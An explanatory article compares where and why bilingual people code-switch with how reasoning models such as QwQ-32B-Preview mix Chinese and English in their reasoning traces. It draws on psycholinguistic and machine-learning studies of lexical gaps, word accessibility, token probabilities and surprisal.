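# Where bilingual people and reasoning models switch language, and whether the causes are alike

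## What counts as a language switch in a person and in a model

Code-switching is changing from one language to another within a conversation, sentence or text. It is very common among bilingual people, in both speech and writing. Reasoning models, which are language models that write out a long working before they answer, seem to do much the same. When such a model receives a mathematics problem in Chinese, English words and sometimes whole English sentences appear in its working. Psycholinguists, who study how people produce and understand language, have several explanations for why people switch, but it is an open question whether any of them applies to the models.

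Calvillo, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *Surprisal Predicts Code-Switching in Chinese-English Bilingual Text*, give a simple human example: 洗衣房在basement ("The laundry room is in the basement"). Only the last word is English, used in place of the Chinese 地下室 (*dìxiàshì*). Linguists call this an insertional switch, in which a word or short phrase from one language appears in a sentence of another. The language that supplies the sentence frame, here Chinese, is the matrix language. The researchers collected posts from the online forums of Chinese students at three Pennsylvania universities, and more than half of the switches in them were single words.

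In larger switches, a speaker finishes a sentence in one language, begins the next in another, and may stay there for some time. In both cases the switch point is the first word in the new language, but the causes may differ. A missing word could explain why someone says "basement", but could hardly explain why the next four sentences are in English too.

### How two languages get into a model's working

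A language model produces text one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word, or a character or two. At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far. The software picks one token, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. A model trained on Chinese and English has tokens from both languages in its vocabulary, so either language is possible at every step. A switch happens when the software picks a token from the language not in use.

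The meaning of a switch in a model depends on how the software picks each token. With sampling, it draws at random according to the probabilities, so an unlikely English word will occasionally come up by chance. With greedy decoding, it always takes the most probable token. *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2025), the most detailed study of Chinese and English switching in these models, used greedy decoding. Every switch it recorded therefore happened because a token of the other language had the highest probability, not because of a chance draw.

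A reasoning model writes out its working before its final answer. This working is called a reasoning trace, or chain of thought. Developers train such models using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model attempts a problem, a program checks the final answer, and training makes the kind of output that passed more likely. Because the program checks only the answer, a correct answer earns the same reward whether the trace is in Chinese, English or a mix of both, unless the developers add a separate reward for keeping to one language. The Chinese company DeepSeek did this for its model R1.

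Li and colleagues print a trace for a Chinese-language problem on finding the polar coordinates of the point (0, 3). The trace begins in Chinese with the formula for the angle, the inverse tangent of *y*/*x*, which doesn't work when *x* is zero. The model then outputs 因为除法会undefined, "because the division becomes undefined", with one English word in a Chinese frame, as in the laundry-room sentence. The next clause is in English, "given point is (0,3), so x=0 and y=3", and then the trace returns to Chinese. Another trace has a Chinese remark that further simplification may still be needed, then switches to English with "maybe I made a mistake in calculating the cross product" and continues in English. Both sizes of human switch therefore have a counterpart in the traces, at least on the surface.

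### Code-switching, language mixing, language confusion

Researchers have not settled on a name for language switching in models, and each name in use carries an assumption about it. Li and colleagues often call it code-switching, the term used for people, and conclude that it is "a strategic reasoning behavior". Borrowing the word makes that conclusion easier to reach than it should be. A bilingual person who code-switches could usually have stayed in one language and had some reason to switch. Saying either of these things about a model requires evidence.

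The term "language confusion" suggests a mistake. *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs* (Shafique and Marchisio, 2026) uses it for unintended changes of language, as distinct from natural code-switching, which the paper describes as intentional and linguistically meaningful. The prompts told each model to reason and answer in a particular language. A trace in English after an instruction to reason in Arabic is clearly an error, but only relative to what the user wanted, and calling it "confusion" doesn't establish what happened in the model.

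"Language mixing" is the most neutral of the terms. *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (Wang, Lange and colleagues, 2025) defines it as reasoning steps that contain tokens from languages other than the prompt's, without making a claim about causes. This definition includes a trace written entirely in English after a question in Hindi, even though the language never changes within the trace. Only the narrower sense, in which the trace itself contains more than one language, gives switch points that can be compared with a bilingual person's.

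### Finding and counting the switches

Language switches are awkward to count in mathematical text because Chinese mathematicians also write *sin*, *x* and *ABC* in Latin letters. Li and colleagues therefore first delete mathematical notation (formulas, digits, brackets, operators and Greek letters). They then sort the remaining text into runs of Chinese characters and runs of Latin letters. Next, they discard Latin strings that are probably not English words: single letters, function names, common labels for variables and figures, and any string of two or three capitals. They record a switch wherever two neighbouring stretches of the remaining text differ in language.

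They applied this to QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model that Alibaba's Qwen team released in 2024. They gave it problems from MATH500, a set of 500 at high-school and early undergraduate level, each in a Chinese and an English version. The model switched language at least once in 77.4% of its answers to Chinese prompts, with an average of 7.22 switches per problem, but in only 0.6% of its answers to English prompts. It was about equally good in both languages, solving 90.6% of the problems in Chinese and 92.6% in English, so a general failure to do mathematics in Chinese doesn't explain the difference.

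The figure of 7.22 counts switches in both directions, so one English word inside a Chinese sentence makes two switches, one into English and one out. Seven switches are therefore roughly four departures from Chinese. Most answers to Chinese prompts contain a switch, but only 4.28% of the tokens are English.

Li and colleagues ran the same count on two later reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1.

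| Model | Answers to Chinese prompts with a switch | Switches per problem, Chinese prompts | Tokens not in Chinese, Chinese prompts | Answers to English prompts with a switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 77.4% | 7.22 | 4.28% | 0.6% |
| QwQ-32B | 29.2% | 6.20 | 0.48% | 0.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 27.1% | 4.39 | 0.38% | 0.0% |

The later models mix languages in far fewer of their answers, but the average number of switches falls much less. If that average covers all the problems, as its description suggests, the QwQ-32B answers that mix languages contain about 21 switches each, against about 9 for the preview version. The newer model seems to start mixing rarely but to keep switching once it has started. Li and colleagues suspect that the Qwen team added some constraint on language to the later release. They did their closer analyses on the preview version, partly because few public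 models mix languages so freely, so most of what they report about switch points describes an extreme case.

The counting rule also has gaps. It excludes abbreviations such as GCD, for greatest common divisor, along with the names of triangles, but it counts personal names. Li and colleagues give "Cauchy 方程" (Cauchy equation) as an example of switching to English for a technical term, although "Cauchy" is a French surname that mathematicians everywhere use.

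Calvillo and colleagues first searched mostly Chinese posts for any English word and found 4,740 sentences. Many of the English words were proper nouns or had no clear Chinese translation, such as the name of a bar in Pittsburgh. The researchers removed those sentences, along with internet slang and fragments, and kept 1,690. Their evidence on people is therefore about words with an available Chinese equivalent, while the count for the models also includes names that the human study would have excluded, which matters for any comparison between the two.

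Sorting by script can separate Chinese from English but not English from French. Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Think Multilingual, Not Harder*, cover many more languages and use software that assigns a language to each word. It was right for 93.3% of words in a check of 140 traces. That is good for the task, but the 6.7% error rate exceeds the 4.28% of tokens that were not in Chinese in QwQ-32B-Preview's answers. They also treat the language with the most tokens as the matrix language, which is convenient, but linguists define the matrix language by grammar. Shafique and Marchisio use the coarsest measure, assigning one language to the whole trace and reporting the share of traces in the requested language. A Chinese trace containing the word "undefined" would therefore count as Chinese.

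### How common mixing is in newer models

Two papers from 2026 seem to disagree about this. Lin and Jurgens collected about 7,000 traces from 15 models, with prompts in 18 languages. In many of these traces, the model mixed languages spontaneously after a prompt in a single language. English prompts, unlike the others, usually produced no mixing, which fits the 0.6% that Li and colleagues found. Winata, Anugraha and colleagues (2026) report instead, in *Can Large Language Models Understand, Reason About, and Generate Code-Switched Text?*, that the traces of the reasoning models they tested were "consistently in English", even when most of the question was in another language.

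The two teams gave their models different tasks. Winata and colleagues had another model rewrite short factual English questions as a mixture of English and a second language, in 16 variants that included Hindi, Korean and Toba Batak. The questions therefore usually contained some English, and answering them mostly required recalling a fact. Lin and Jurgens used prompts in one language and a broader range of reasoning tasks. Winata and colleagues also report their finding as a general observation, not a rate, so it may well be compatible with occasional foreign words in the traces. Probably neither result is a mistake, and a model can use English from the first word or move between languages, depending on the prompt.

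Shafique and Marchisio report a case of the settled kind. They gave Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, a 2025 model from the Qwen team, mathematics problems in eight languages and told it to reason in the language of the problem. For Arabic, none of its reasoning traces were in Arabic at any level of difficulty, and the results for Bengali, French, Swahili and Telugu were similar. For Chinese and Russian, more than 90% of its traces were in the requested language even on the hardest problems. The final answers were in the requested language in at least 90% of cases for all eight languages, so a user who saw only the answers could not tell when the model had reasoned in English.

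Most of these counts come from open-weight models, whose traces outsiders can generate and read. There is little evidence about the leading companies' own models. *The unintelligibility is ours*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, cites the system card (the developer's report of its tests) for OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. According to the essay, the card rates the model as worse than its predecessors on language mixing. This report is second-hand and gives no rate, but it is evidence against the idea that mixing was a temporary fault of the first Chinese reasoning models.

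### The human causes

People switch for social reasons as well as mental ones. Calvillo and colleagues cite a study of Norwegian villagers who moved from dialect to standard Norwegian once they sensed outsiders were present. A model has no such audience to adjust to in a reasoning trace, so the causes that might plausibly apply to it are those involving words, topics and effort.

A speaker may switch because the language in use has no word for quite the intended meaning. Li, Scontras and Futrell (2024), in *On the communicative utility of code-switching*, suggest that this can happen even with "basement", since the English word and 地下室 may bring different kinds of building to mind. A speaker may also know the word in both languages but find that one comes more quickly. Bilinguals associate some subjects with one language, so someone who studied chemistry in English switches to English when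 chemistry comes up. Speaking only one language may also require a bilingual to hold the other back, which becomes harder when the task takes up most of their attention.

Li and colleagues find the parallel with models plausible because both people and models may need precision, economy and relief from load, but this doesn't establish what causes a particular switch. The English word "undefined" might appear in the Chinese trace because the Chinese terms are less exact, because the English one was more available, because mathematics in the training data is so often in English, or because the model had reached an awkward step. Under greedy decoding, the first token of "undefined" must have been the most probable token at that point. Each of the human causes could explain why, and each would produce switches in somewhat different places.

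## Missing words, technical terms and words that come more readily

A lexical gap is the absence of a word for what someone wants to say. Sometimes the language has no such word. English has no name of its own for *pozole*, a Mexican soup of hominy and pork, so a bilingual speaking English has to use the Spanish word or describe the dish. In other cases the language has a word but the speaker never learned it, which often happens to children and language learners.

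Accessibility concerns words that the speaker knows. Sarkis and Montag (2021), in *The effect of lexical accessibility on Spanish-English intra-sentential codeswitching*, define it as the ease with which a speaker retrieves and produces a word. Someone may know the Spanish for "wheelbarrow" but need a second to find it, and by then the English word has already come to mind. This differs from a gap in vocabulary, where waiting doesn't help because the speaker has no word to retrieve.

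In a middle case, a translation exists and comes to mind quickly but doesn't quite fit. "Basement" and 地下室 are again an example, because, as Li, Scontras and Futrell point out, tall apartment buildings are far more common in China than single-family houses. They also mention the Spanish *cariño*, which combines liking and affection in a way that no single English word does. "Cat" and 猫 mean nearly the same thing, so a speaker has little reason to switch.

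These explanations predict different patterns of switching. If a language has no word for a meaning, everyone who wants to express that meaning should be affected. If a speaker just doesn't know the word, the switching should stop once they learn it. How readily a word comes to mind varies between speakers and from moment to moment, so the same person might say "basement" one day and 地下室 the next. A poor fit should cause switching only when the difference in meaning matters, for instance when the basement is under an American house.

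### Gaps and poor translations in people

Bilingual children are a natural group to study for gaps because their vocabularies are uneven. *Development of intrasentential code-switching patterns in Spanish-speaking English learners* describes how a child may know more prepositions in English but more conjunctions in Spanish. The child then often switches into the other language for the missing words. On this view, switching to fill gaps should decline as the child learns more of the weaker language. But a decline alone wouldn't prove that gaps were the cause, because practice also makes known words easier to retrieve.

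Some linguists have argued that adults switch most naturally for words that have no translation. Part of the support is an anecdote from earlier work, which Koronkiewicz and Delgado (2024) retell in *The effect of lexical triggers on Spanish-English code-switched judgment tasks*. Researchers asked a bilingual speaker of Taiwanese and Spanish about Spanish questions that ended in Taiwanese. When the Taiwanese part was about books, she found the sentence odd and asked why she would switch there. So the researchers instead used *ba-tzang*, a Taiwanese rice dumpling that has no Spanish name.

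Koronkiewicz and Delgado tested the idea with 21 adults in Illinois who had all learned Spanish in early childhood and regularly mixed it with English. The participants rated the acceptability of mixed sentences on a seven-point scale. One sentence began in English with "He's going to serve us" and switched to Spanish at the word *pozole*. A matching sentence had *sopa* ("soup") instead. If a missing English word makes a switch more natural, sentences like the one with *pozole* should have scored higher, but the two types did not differ significantly (p = 0.623, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large more than half the time).

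The result shows that a switch can sound natural even when it doesn't fill a gap, but gaps may still affect what people say. Every type of sentence averaged above 6 out of 7, which left little room for one type to score higher than another, and rating a sentence is a different task from producing one.

Li, Scontras and Futrell studied what people had said and written to find out whether the English nouns that Chinese speakers switch to have worse Chinese equivalents than other nouns. To measure this, they used word vectors, which are lists of numbers that a program computes from the contexts in which each word occurs. Words with similar uses have similar vectors, and the vectors of two languages can be aligned so that "cat" and 猫 end up close together.

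The researchers combined the 150,000 most frequent English words and the 150,000 most frequent Chinese words from vectors trained on Wikipedia. For each English noun, they found the nearest Chinese word and calculated the cosine similarity of the two vectors *a* and *b*:

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖)

Here *a* · *b* is the dot product and ‖*a*‖ is the length of *a*. The value is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. A low value means that even the nearest Chinese word is not close in meaning.

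The switches came from the Pittsburgh forum posts that Calvillo and colleagues had collected and from recorded conversations in Hong Kong, all by native Mandarin speakers. For each sentence with a switch, the researchers found an all-Chinese sentence with a similar grammatical structure and took the noun in the same position as the switched word. For example, they matched a sentence about a kitchen with a small 吧台 (bar) to one about a living room with a small "balcony". They machine-translated the comparison noun into English and looked for its nearest Chinese neighbour in the same way.

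In the forum posts, the 176 switched nouns had an average cosine similarity of 0.434 to their nearest Chinese word, compared with about 0.468 for the comparison nouns. In the conversations, the 477 switched nouns averaged 0.448 and the comparison nouns about 0.461. Both differences were statistically significant in each of five random selections of comparison nouns, but they were small. The published test statistics imply an average difference of about a third of a standard deviation in the posts and about an eighth in the conversations. The researchers found the same pattern when they measured the distance between the word vectors, but this is hardly separate confirmation. Their averages suggest that all the vectors had a length of one, in which case distance and cosine similarity carry the same information.

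Some of the difference may come from how the researchers chose the comparison nouns. Each one started out as a Chinese word, and they kept it only if it had a single-word English translation. A close Chinese equivalent was therefore almost guaranteed for these nouns, but not for the switched nouns, which started out in English. The matching also didn't control for word length or predictability, though earlier studies had linked both to switching.

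This is modest evidence that people switch when the available word fits less well, but not of gaps in the strict sense. Li, Scontras and Futrell note that a combination of Chinese words might express the meaning accurately, and suggest that switching is faster and shorter.

Their explanation for the smaller difference in speech also involves accessibility. A speaker may not have time to search for a Chinese word, even if a good one exists. Someone typing a forum post has more time, and also a reason to look harder for a Chinese word, because typing an English one usually means changing the keyboard input. If this is right, some of the switches in the conversations happened because a suitable Chinese word didn't come quickly enough.

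### When people know both words

Psychologists usually study accessibility by showing bilinguals pictures of common objects and letting them name each one in either language. The objects have names in both languages, so missing words should rarely explain a switch. Gollan and Ferreira (2009), in *Should I Stay or Should I Switch?*, used this method with younger and older Spanish-English bilinguals. The participants mixed their languages without being told when to, even though switching slowed them down.

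*Voluntary language switching*, a later paper by de Bruin, Samuel and Duñabeitia (2018), gives the rates. Balanced bilinguals, who were about equally proficient in both languages, switched on 35% of the pictures, and unbalanced bilinguals on 24%. Gollan and Ferreira suggested that the unbalanced group used their weaker language only for words that came easily in it. This would explain why they were quicker in that language when they had a free choice than when they had to use it for every picture. But a free choice also made them quicker on pictures that they didn't strongly prefer to name in one language, so avoiding hard words can't be the whole explanation.

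De Bruin and colleagues tested the link more directly by measuring accessibility before giving people a choice. They showed 96 young Spanish-Basque bilingual adults from the Basque Country 30 pictures with their names in both languages. The participants then named the pictures in Basque only and in Spanish only, which gave the researchers a naming time for each person, picture and language. Finally, the participants completed 360 trials in which they could choose either language. The researchers told them to use the first word that came to mind, but not to stay in one language throughout.

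This design comes close to separating the effect of how readily words come to mind from the effect of missing words. In the second experiment, people named about 98% of the pictures correctly even when they had to use a particular language, so they clearly knew the words.

The slower someone had been to name a picture in Basque, the more often they later named it in Spanish, and slow Spanish naming likewise led to more Basque. The effect was reliable but not large. In the published model, the chance of choosing Spanish was about 43% for a picture with an average Basque naming time and about 47.5% for one that was slower by one standard deviation. Most of the variation in people's choices must have come from something else.

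Slow Basque naming specifically increased switching into Spanish. Slow Spanish naming made people use Basque more overall, whether or not they had named the previous picture in Basque, so it did not specifically increase switching.

How quickly a particular person found a particular word helped predict which language they chose. The picture's average naming time across all participants, the word's length and how common it was did not. De Bruin and colleagues describe an experiment in which bilingual children used their weaker language more for common words and for words they had learned early. The adults had seen all the names in advance and repeated them many times, which may have evened out such differences between words.

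Naming pictures is quite different from talking in sentences, so Sarkis and Montag designed a task in which Spanish-English bilinguals produced whole sentences and could switch languages as they went. They used how accessible each item's English name was relative to its Spanish name to predict where switches would occur. When speaking Spanish, people switched more often for items whose English names were more accessible.

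They also took longer to speak on those items even when they stayed in Spanish, so switching can't have caused the delay in those cases. More likely, the English word competed with the Spanish one, and Sarkis and Montag suggest that switching relieves that competition. Their finding concerns Spanish sentences with English words in them, so the Basque experiments are a better source of evidence on switching in both directions.

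People who switch languages to save effort can avoid the delay that switching can cause, but apparently only under rather special conditions. In *Speaking Two Languages for the Price of One*, Kleinman and Gollan (2016) found that when people switched only because a word was more accessible in the other language, they named pictures as quickly as when they used one language throughout. As de Bruin and colleagues explain, this required people to pick the easier language for each picture and keep using it for that picture. When they simply said whichever word came to mind first, switching was as slow as it was on command.

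### English words in a Chinese trace

Li and colleagues propose explanations for QwQ-32B-Preview's switching that are fairly close to the two human ones. They cite research on bilingual children by Kuzyk and colleagues (2020) for the idea that switching fills lexical gaps, and they sort the model's switches into four patterns, two of which are about words.

The most common pattern is a switch for a single word or short phrase. Li and colleagues attribute this mainly to precision or brevity, and their chief example is the word "undefined" in the trace about polar coordinates. Chinese has at least two possible equivalents. 无意义 can also mean "meaningless", and 未定义 may suggest that something has not been defined yet but could be. Li and colleagues consider "undefined" more exact than either. It also takes the model one token instead of two, which could instead explain the switch without any difference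 in meaning.

As with "basement", a translation exists but fits less well. The argument is weaker for "undefined", though. Chinese school textbooks use 无意义 for division by zero, and no reader of a mathematics problem would think it meant wasted effort. The English word also has the flaw that Li and colleagues find in 未定义, since something undefined now could be defined later.

Another of their examples counts against this claim. In an otherwise English trace, the model writes "the ratio of 相似 triangles", using the Chinese word for "similar". The two words mean exactly the same thing in geometry, so precision can hardly be the reason for the switch. One example doesn't refute the general claim, but it shows that a phrase-level switch can occur with no obvious gain in meaning.

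The other pattern is the use of English technical terms in Chinese sentences, such as "Cauchy", "Pythagorean identity" and "polynomial long division". Li and colleagues explain this pattern differently. They think it likely that the model has limited capacity to store specialised translations in several languages, which would be something like a gap in a speaker's knowledge. Chinese has a term for polynomial long division, 多项式长除法, but on this account the model might never have learned it well.

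Some foreign technical terms may not need such an explanation. *Language Confusion Gate* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives "Python" and "ReLU" (a function in neural networks) as terms that people routinely write in Latin letters in other languages. A person who writes "Python" in a Chinese sentence is following normal usage, and a model trained on such sentences will do the same. "Cauchy" might be another such term, at least in some mathematical writing, but "polynomial long division" is harder to explain this way.

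Li and colleagues based these patterns and explanations on their reading of the traces. They don't report how many switches fit each pattern or test the explanations, which they mostly hedge with words such as "likely". The patterns usefully describe what the English words look like, but the explanations for the switches are conjectures.

### Does the model lack the Chinese word?

Li and colleagues' own examples suggest that a missing word or a poor translation often doesn't explain the switch. In the polar coordinates trace, the model explains in Chinese that the angle runs from the positive *x*-axis, which it writes as 正*x*轴. A few lines later it explains the same angle again in Chinese, but writes "positive x-axis". The meaning is the same both times, so neither cause can explain why only the second sentence contains English.

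By the second explanation, "positive y-axis" had already appeared three times in the trace, and language models tend to repeat wording from earlier in a text. Repetition may well explain some of the later English phrases, though not the first, and it would help explain why some traces contain many switches.

There is similar evidence about technical terms. In a later experiment, Li and colleagues trained a small classifier to force or block switches in the same model. One forced switch put "Cauchy-Schwarz inequality" in place of 柯西-施瓦茨不等式, which the model had been about to produce. That term includes 柯西, the Chinese form of "Cauchy", so a missing Chinese word can't explain why "Cauchy" appears in English elsewhere. The model also still solved most of the Chinese problems when Li and colleagues barred it from producing any English, which would be difficult if it lacked much of the Chinese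 vocabulary.

Zhang and colleagues provide a broader test, although not on reasoning traces. They studied Qwen3-8B, a small model from the Qwen team, as it translated English sentences into languages such as Arabic, Hebrew, Korean and Thai. They selected sentences whose published human translation contained no Latin letters, so that any English word in the model's translation would count as an error. Since a human translator had expressed every sentence without Latin script, the target language must have had some way to do it, and any gap would have to be in the model rather than in the language.

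The researchers then looked at what they call confusion points, where the tokens that the software might pick next included one in a different language from the previous token. At 56.74% of these points, the wrong-language token was the most probable. At 99.29%, at least one of the three most probable tokens was in the right language.

A model writing in Chinese might give "undefined" a probability of 40% and the first token of 无意义 a probability of 35% (these numbers are invented). Greedy decoding would then output the English word every time. A reader who saw only the output might conclude that the model had no Chinese word to use, although the Chinese word was a close second. If the model really lacked the word, we would expect the right-language tokens to be far down the list. The 99.29% figure shows that this almost never happened, and the two languages were often close in rank.

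This argument has a weakness, because a token in the right language isn't necessarily the start of the right word. It might begin a paraphrase or take the sentence in another direction. A person who lacks a word can do the same. An English speaker who doesn't know the word *pozole* can still say "a kind of soup". The figure therefore shows that the model nearly always had some way to continue in the right language, but not that it had the specific word.

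The researchers' experiment with blocking wrong-language tokens helps with this. They trained a small network, the "gate" of the title, to predict which groups of languages were appropriate at each step. The system then barred tokens from the other groups, without changing the model. The share of Qwen3-8B's translations containing unwanted Latin letters fell from 12.1% to 2.0%, and the share with unwanted Chinese or Japanese characters fell from 4.5% to 0.1%. Translation quality stayed at 12.1 on BLEU, a standard measure of how closely a translation's wording matches a human one.

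The model's translations didn't get worse on average when it couldn't use English, as they should have if it had been using English for lack of a suitable word. But most of the translations had no confusion in them to begin with, so some damage to the affected ones might not show in the average. A missing word is also a hard way to explain one error that Zhang and colleagues describe. In a Korean sentence about police officers entering a prison yard, "yard" appears in English, although Korean has the everyday word 마당.

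These results come from translation into languages the model handles less well than Chinese or English. A small model translating into Hebrew may have gaps in vocabulary that a larger one reasoning in Chinese doesn't, so the evidence against such gaps should apply at least as strongly to mathematical reasoning in Chinese. This is an inference, because Zhang and colleagues didn't run the same ranking analysis on reasoning traces.

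### Why the wrong language can rank first

Zhang and colleagues also found a partial explanation for the ranking. At each step, a language model summarises the text so far as a vector *h*. Every token *i* in the vocabulary has a vector of its own, *e*ᵢ. The model gives the token a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities:

logitᵢ = *h* · *e*ᵢ = ‖*h*‖ ‖*e*ᵢ‖ cos(*h*, *e*ᵢ)

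The cosine depends on how well the token suits the context, but the length of the token's vector, ‖*e*ᵢ‖, is the same in every context. A token with a long vector can therefore outscore one that suits the context slightly better.

The longest 5% of all token vectors in Qwen3-8B included 10.74% of the Chinese and Japanese tokens and 4.61% of the tokens in Latin script, but only 0.14% of the tokens from languages with less training data. When the researchers divided each score by the length of the token's vector, the wrong-language tokens that had ranked high at a confusion point dropped out of the top ten.

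This resembles a difference in accessibility more than a gap in vocabulary. The token in the right language exists and suits the context, but another token has an advantage that doesn't depend on what the sentence is about. This may be similar to what happens in a bilingual person whose stronger language always comes to mind faster.

However, the explanation fails for Chinese and English, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, because both languages have many long vectors. In Qwen3-8B, the imbalance would favour Chinese. The vectors in QwQ-32B-Preview may differ, but this explanation gives no reason to expect English words in Chinese mathematics. The model probably ranks "undefined" first in a Chinese sentence because of the cosine, which reflects everything the model has learned about which words follow which.

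### A probability is not a retrieval time

Accessibility in people is about time and effort, and a bilingual who uses the quicker word avoids a delay. De Bruin and colleagues measured accessibility in milliseconds, and Sarkis and Montag found that people spoke for longer when the other language's word was highly accessible. We therefore can't simply say that English words are more accessible to the model.

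A language model has no such delay to avoid. It scores the whole vocabulary at every step, so the amount of computation is the same whichever token ranks highest, and a lower-ranked token takes no longer to produce. If the software picked 无 instead of "undefined", the model would produce it just as fast. A word with more tokens does take more steps, but people's naming times don't measure token count.

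A token's probability also combines causes that the human experiments try to separate. The Chinese term might rank second because it fits the meaning less well, as Li and colleagues suggest for "undefined". It might also be less common in the mathematical texts that the model learned from, or the English term might have appeared a few lines earlier. Each of these would lower the Chinese token's probability and could produce the same ranking. So the ranking makes a missing word unlikely in most cases, but it doesn't show whether the Chinese term is a poor translation or a word that comes less readily.

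The Basque experiments suggest a way to test whether a model switches because it is generally weak on a Chinese term or because of the particular context. De Bruin and colleagues first measured how quickly each person found each word without a choice of language, then looked at which language people used when given a choice. For a model, a researcher could bar English and record how probable each Chinese term is in text that is entirely in Chinese. If the terms with low probabilities are the ones that appear in English once it is allowed, a general weakness on those Chinese terms would be a good explanation. If the model gives 未定义 a high probability in all-Chinese text but still switches to "undefined" elsewhere, the cause must lie in the particular context. Neither Li and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues report such a test.

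## Unpredictable words and uncertain models

Researchers can estimate probabilities for the words that people write or say, much like those a language model computes for its next token. Psycholinguists have used two quantities derived from these probabilities, surprisal and entropy, to predict where bilinguals switch languages. These quantities are also the natural way to check the common claim that reasoning models switch languages where they are uncertain.

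Surprisal measures how unexpected a word is. If *P*(*w* | *c*) is the probability of the word *w* after the context *c*, then

surprisal(*w*) = −log₂ *P*(*w* | *c*)

Surprisal is measured in bits when the logarithm is to base 2. A word with a probability of 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, one with a probability of 1/8 has 3 bits, and one with a probability of 1/1000 has about 10 bits.

Entropy is the average surprisal of all the words that could come next, with each word counted in proportion to its probability:

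*H*(*c*) = −Σ *P*(*w* | *c*) log₂ *P*(*w* | *c*)

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Entropy is zero when only one word is possible, and it rises as the probability spreads over more words.

Surprisal measures how unexpected a word was, while entropy measures how uncertain the next word was before it was produced. If "basement" has a probability of 1/8 after "the laundry room is in the" and "attic" has a probability of 1/1000, then "basement" has a surprisal of 3 bits and "attic" about 10, but the entropy before the word is the same whichever one follows. A surprising word can also come where entropy is low. After "Merry", nearly everyone expects "Christmas", so the entropy is close to zero, but "Tuesday" would have a very high surprisal.

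### A guessing game in Czech and English

Myslín and Levy (2015), in *Code-Switching and Predictability of Meaning in Discourse*, asked whether bilinguals switch languages for meanings that a listener would not expect. They used three hours of recorded conversation among five Czech-English bilinguals in California. In one passage, a speaker trying to put a friend off a woman says "Tady vidiš že ona je in need" ("Here you see that she is in need"), followed by "A potřebuje entertainment" ("And she needs entertainment"). The speaker expresses the idea of need in English when it is new, then in Czech once the friend has just heard it. Since the speaker could express it in both languages, a missing word can't explain the first switch.

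To test this on more than one example, the researchers studied the two oldest speakers, who had moved to the United States in their early thirties and still mostly spoke Czech. They found 253 stretches of Czech speech that ended in a single English word and 472 that were entirely in Czech. Eleven other bilinguals then listened to the conversations with a tone replacing the last word of each stretch. These listeners had up to six guesses, in either language, before hearing the real word and continuing.

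On average, 25.4% of the guessers correctly guessed a word the speaker had said in English, compared with 41.9% for a word in Czech. The difference remained after Myslín and Levy controlled for ten other factors, including the word's length, its part of speech and the language last used to mention the same thing. Of the factors in their statistical model, only part of speech explained more of the switching than predictability did.

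The effect was much stronger in one speaker than in the other. The published coefficients imply that, for one speaker, the odds of a switch were nearly six times as high at a word nobody guessed as at a word about 70% of the guessers got right. For the other speaker, they were less than twice as high, and the effect was only marginally significant (p = 0.06). Two people are also weak evidence for a claim about bilinguals in general, although the researchers tested whether the effect would extend to other speakers, and the results mostly suggested that it would.

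The game measures something close to the surprisal of a meaning, but the result also depends on wording. Only the original word and its listed translation counted as correct, so a guesser who said "fun" instead of "entertainment" would have been marked wrong despite having the right idea. More importantly, the guessers were listeners, so their difficulty shows that the word was hard for a listener to predict. The speaker, who already had something to say, may not have hesitated.

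### Undoing the switch

A guessing game is slow, so Calvillo and colleagues used a language model to estimate how predictable the words were. Nearly any English word is surprising after several Chinese ones, simply because it is English. A high surprisal for the English word in its Chinese sentence would therefore be a result of the switch and could not explain it.

Calvillo and colleagues therefore had five Chinese students translate the English parts of the forum posts into Chinese. For example, 整个house家具齐全 ("the whole house is fully furnished") became 整个房子家具齐全. The researchers could then measure the surprisal of 房子, the Chinese word that the writer might have used. On average, 33 native Chinese speakers rated a sample of the translations slightly above 4 out of 5 for both accuracy and fluency.

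The researchers paired each translated sentence with a sentence that had a similar sequence of parts of speech, taken from a post written only in Chinese. For the sentence about the house, they chose 全部木头地板，干净 ("all wood floors, clean") and compared 房子 with 木头 ("wood"), the word in the corresponding position. This gave 1,476 pairs. If the Chinese words at the original switch points were more surprising than the words they were compared with, something about the Chinese word, or the idea behind it, made a switch more likely.

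The probabilities came from a 5-gram model, a simple language model that estimates each word's probability from the four words before it. The researchers trained it on Chinese Wikipedia. They then fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how the odds that a sentence had originally contained a switch depend on several factors at once.

Surprisal predicted switching (β = 0.37, p < 0.001) even after controlling for the word's frequency, length and part of speech and the sentence's length. Here β is the change in the log odds of a switch when surprisal rises by two standard deviations. A rise of that size multiplies the odds by about 1.45, which would raise a sentence's chance of containing a switch from 50% to about 59%. This effect is modest, and the length of the Chinese word had a somewhat larger effect (β = 0.47).

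Entropy did not predict switching. Adding it to the regression slightly worsened the usual measures of fit, which penalise extra factors that explain little. Entropy was not significant even as the only predictor. This surprised Calvillo and colleagues, who had expected people to switch both at unexpected words and at points of high uncertainty.

They attribute this to speakers already knowing what they mean. After 洗衣房在 ("the laundry room is in"), a language model spreads its probability over every place a laundry room might be. The person writing the post knows it is in the basement and only has to choose how to say so. Most of the model's uncertainty is therefore irrelevant to the writer. The researchers suggest that entropy given both the preceding words and the intended meaning would be a better measure, but they had no way to compute it.

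They acknowledge that the same objection applies to surprisal, since the person who wrote "basement" was hardly surprised by the word. They take surprisal to reflect how much the previous words help in producing the next one. A word that fits its context well comes easily, while one that the context doesn't suggest takes more effort. On this reading, surprisal measures how accessible a word is in its context, whereas overall frequency measures how accessible it is in general.

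The sentences that had contained switches were translations, but the comparison sentences were ordinary Chinese posts. Slightly unnatural translations would raise the surprisal of words in the first group only. The good ratings make it unlikely that this explains the whole effect, but it could explain part of an effect this size.

### Whether the English word was easier

People who switch to English where the Chinese word is hard to predict may do so because the English word is easier to produce. Calvillo and colleagues couldn't tell, because they measured predictability only in Chinese. Bhattacharya and van Schijndel (2026), in *Code-switching in text and speech challenges information-theoretic speaker design*, measured it in both languages. They reasoned that if ease of production were the whole cause, the English word should be more predictable in an English sentence than its Chinese equivalent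 is in a Chinese one.

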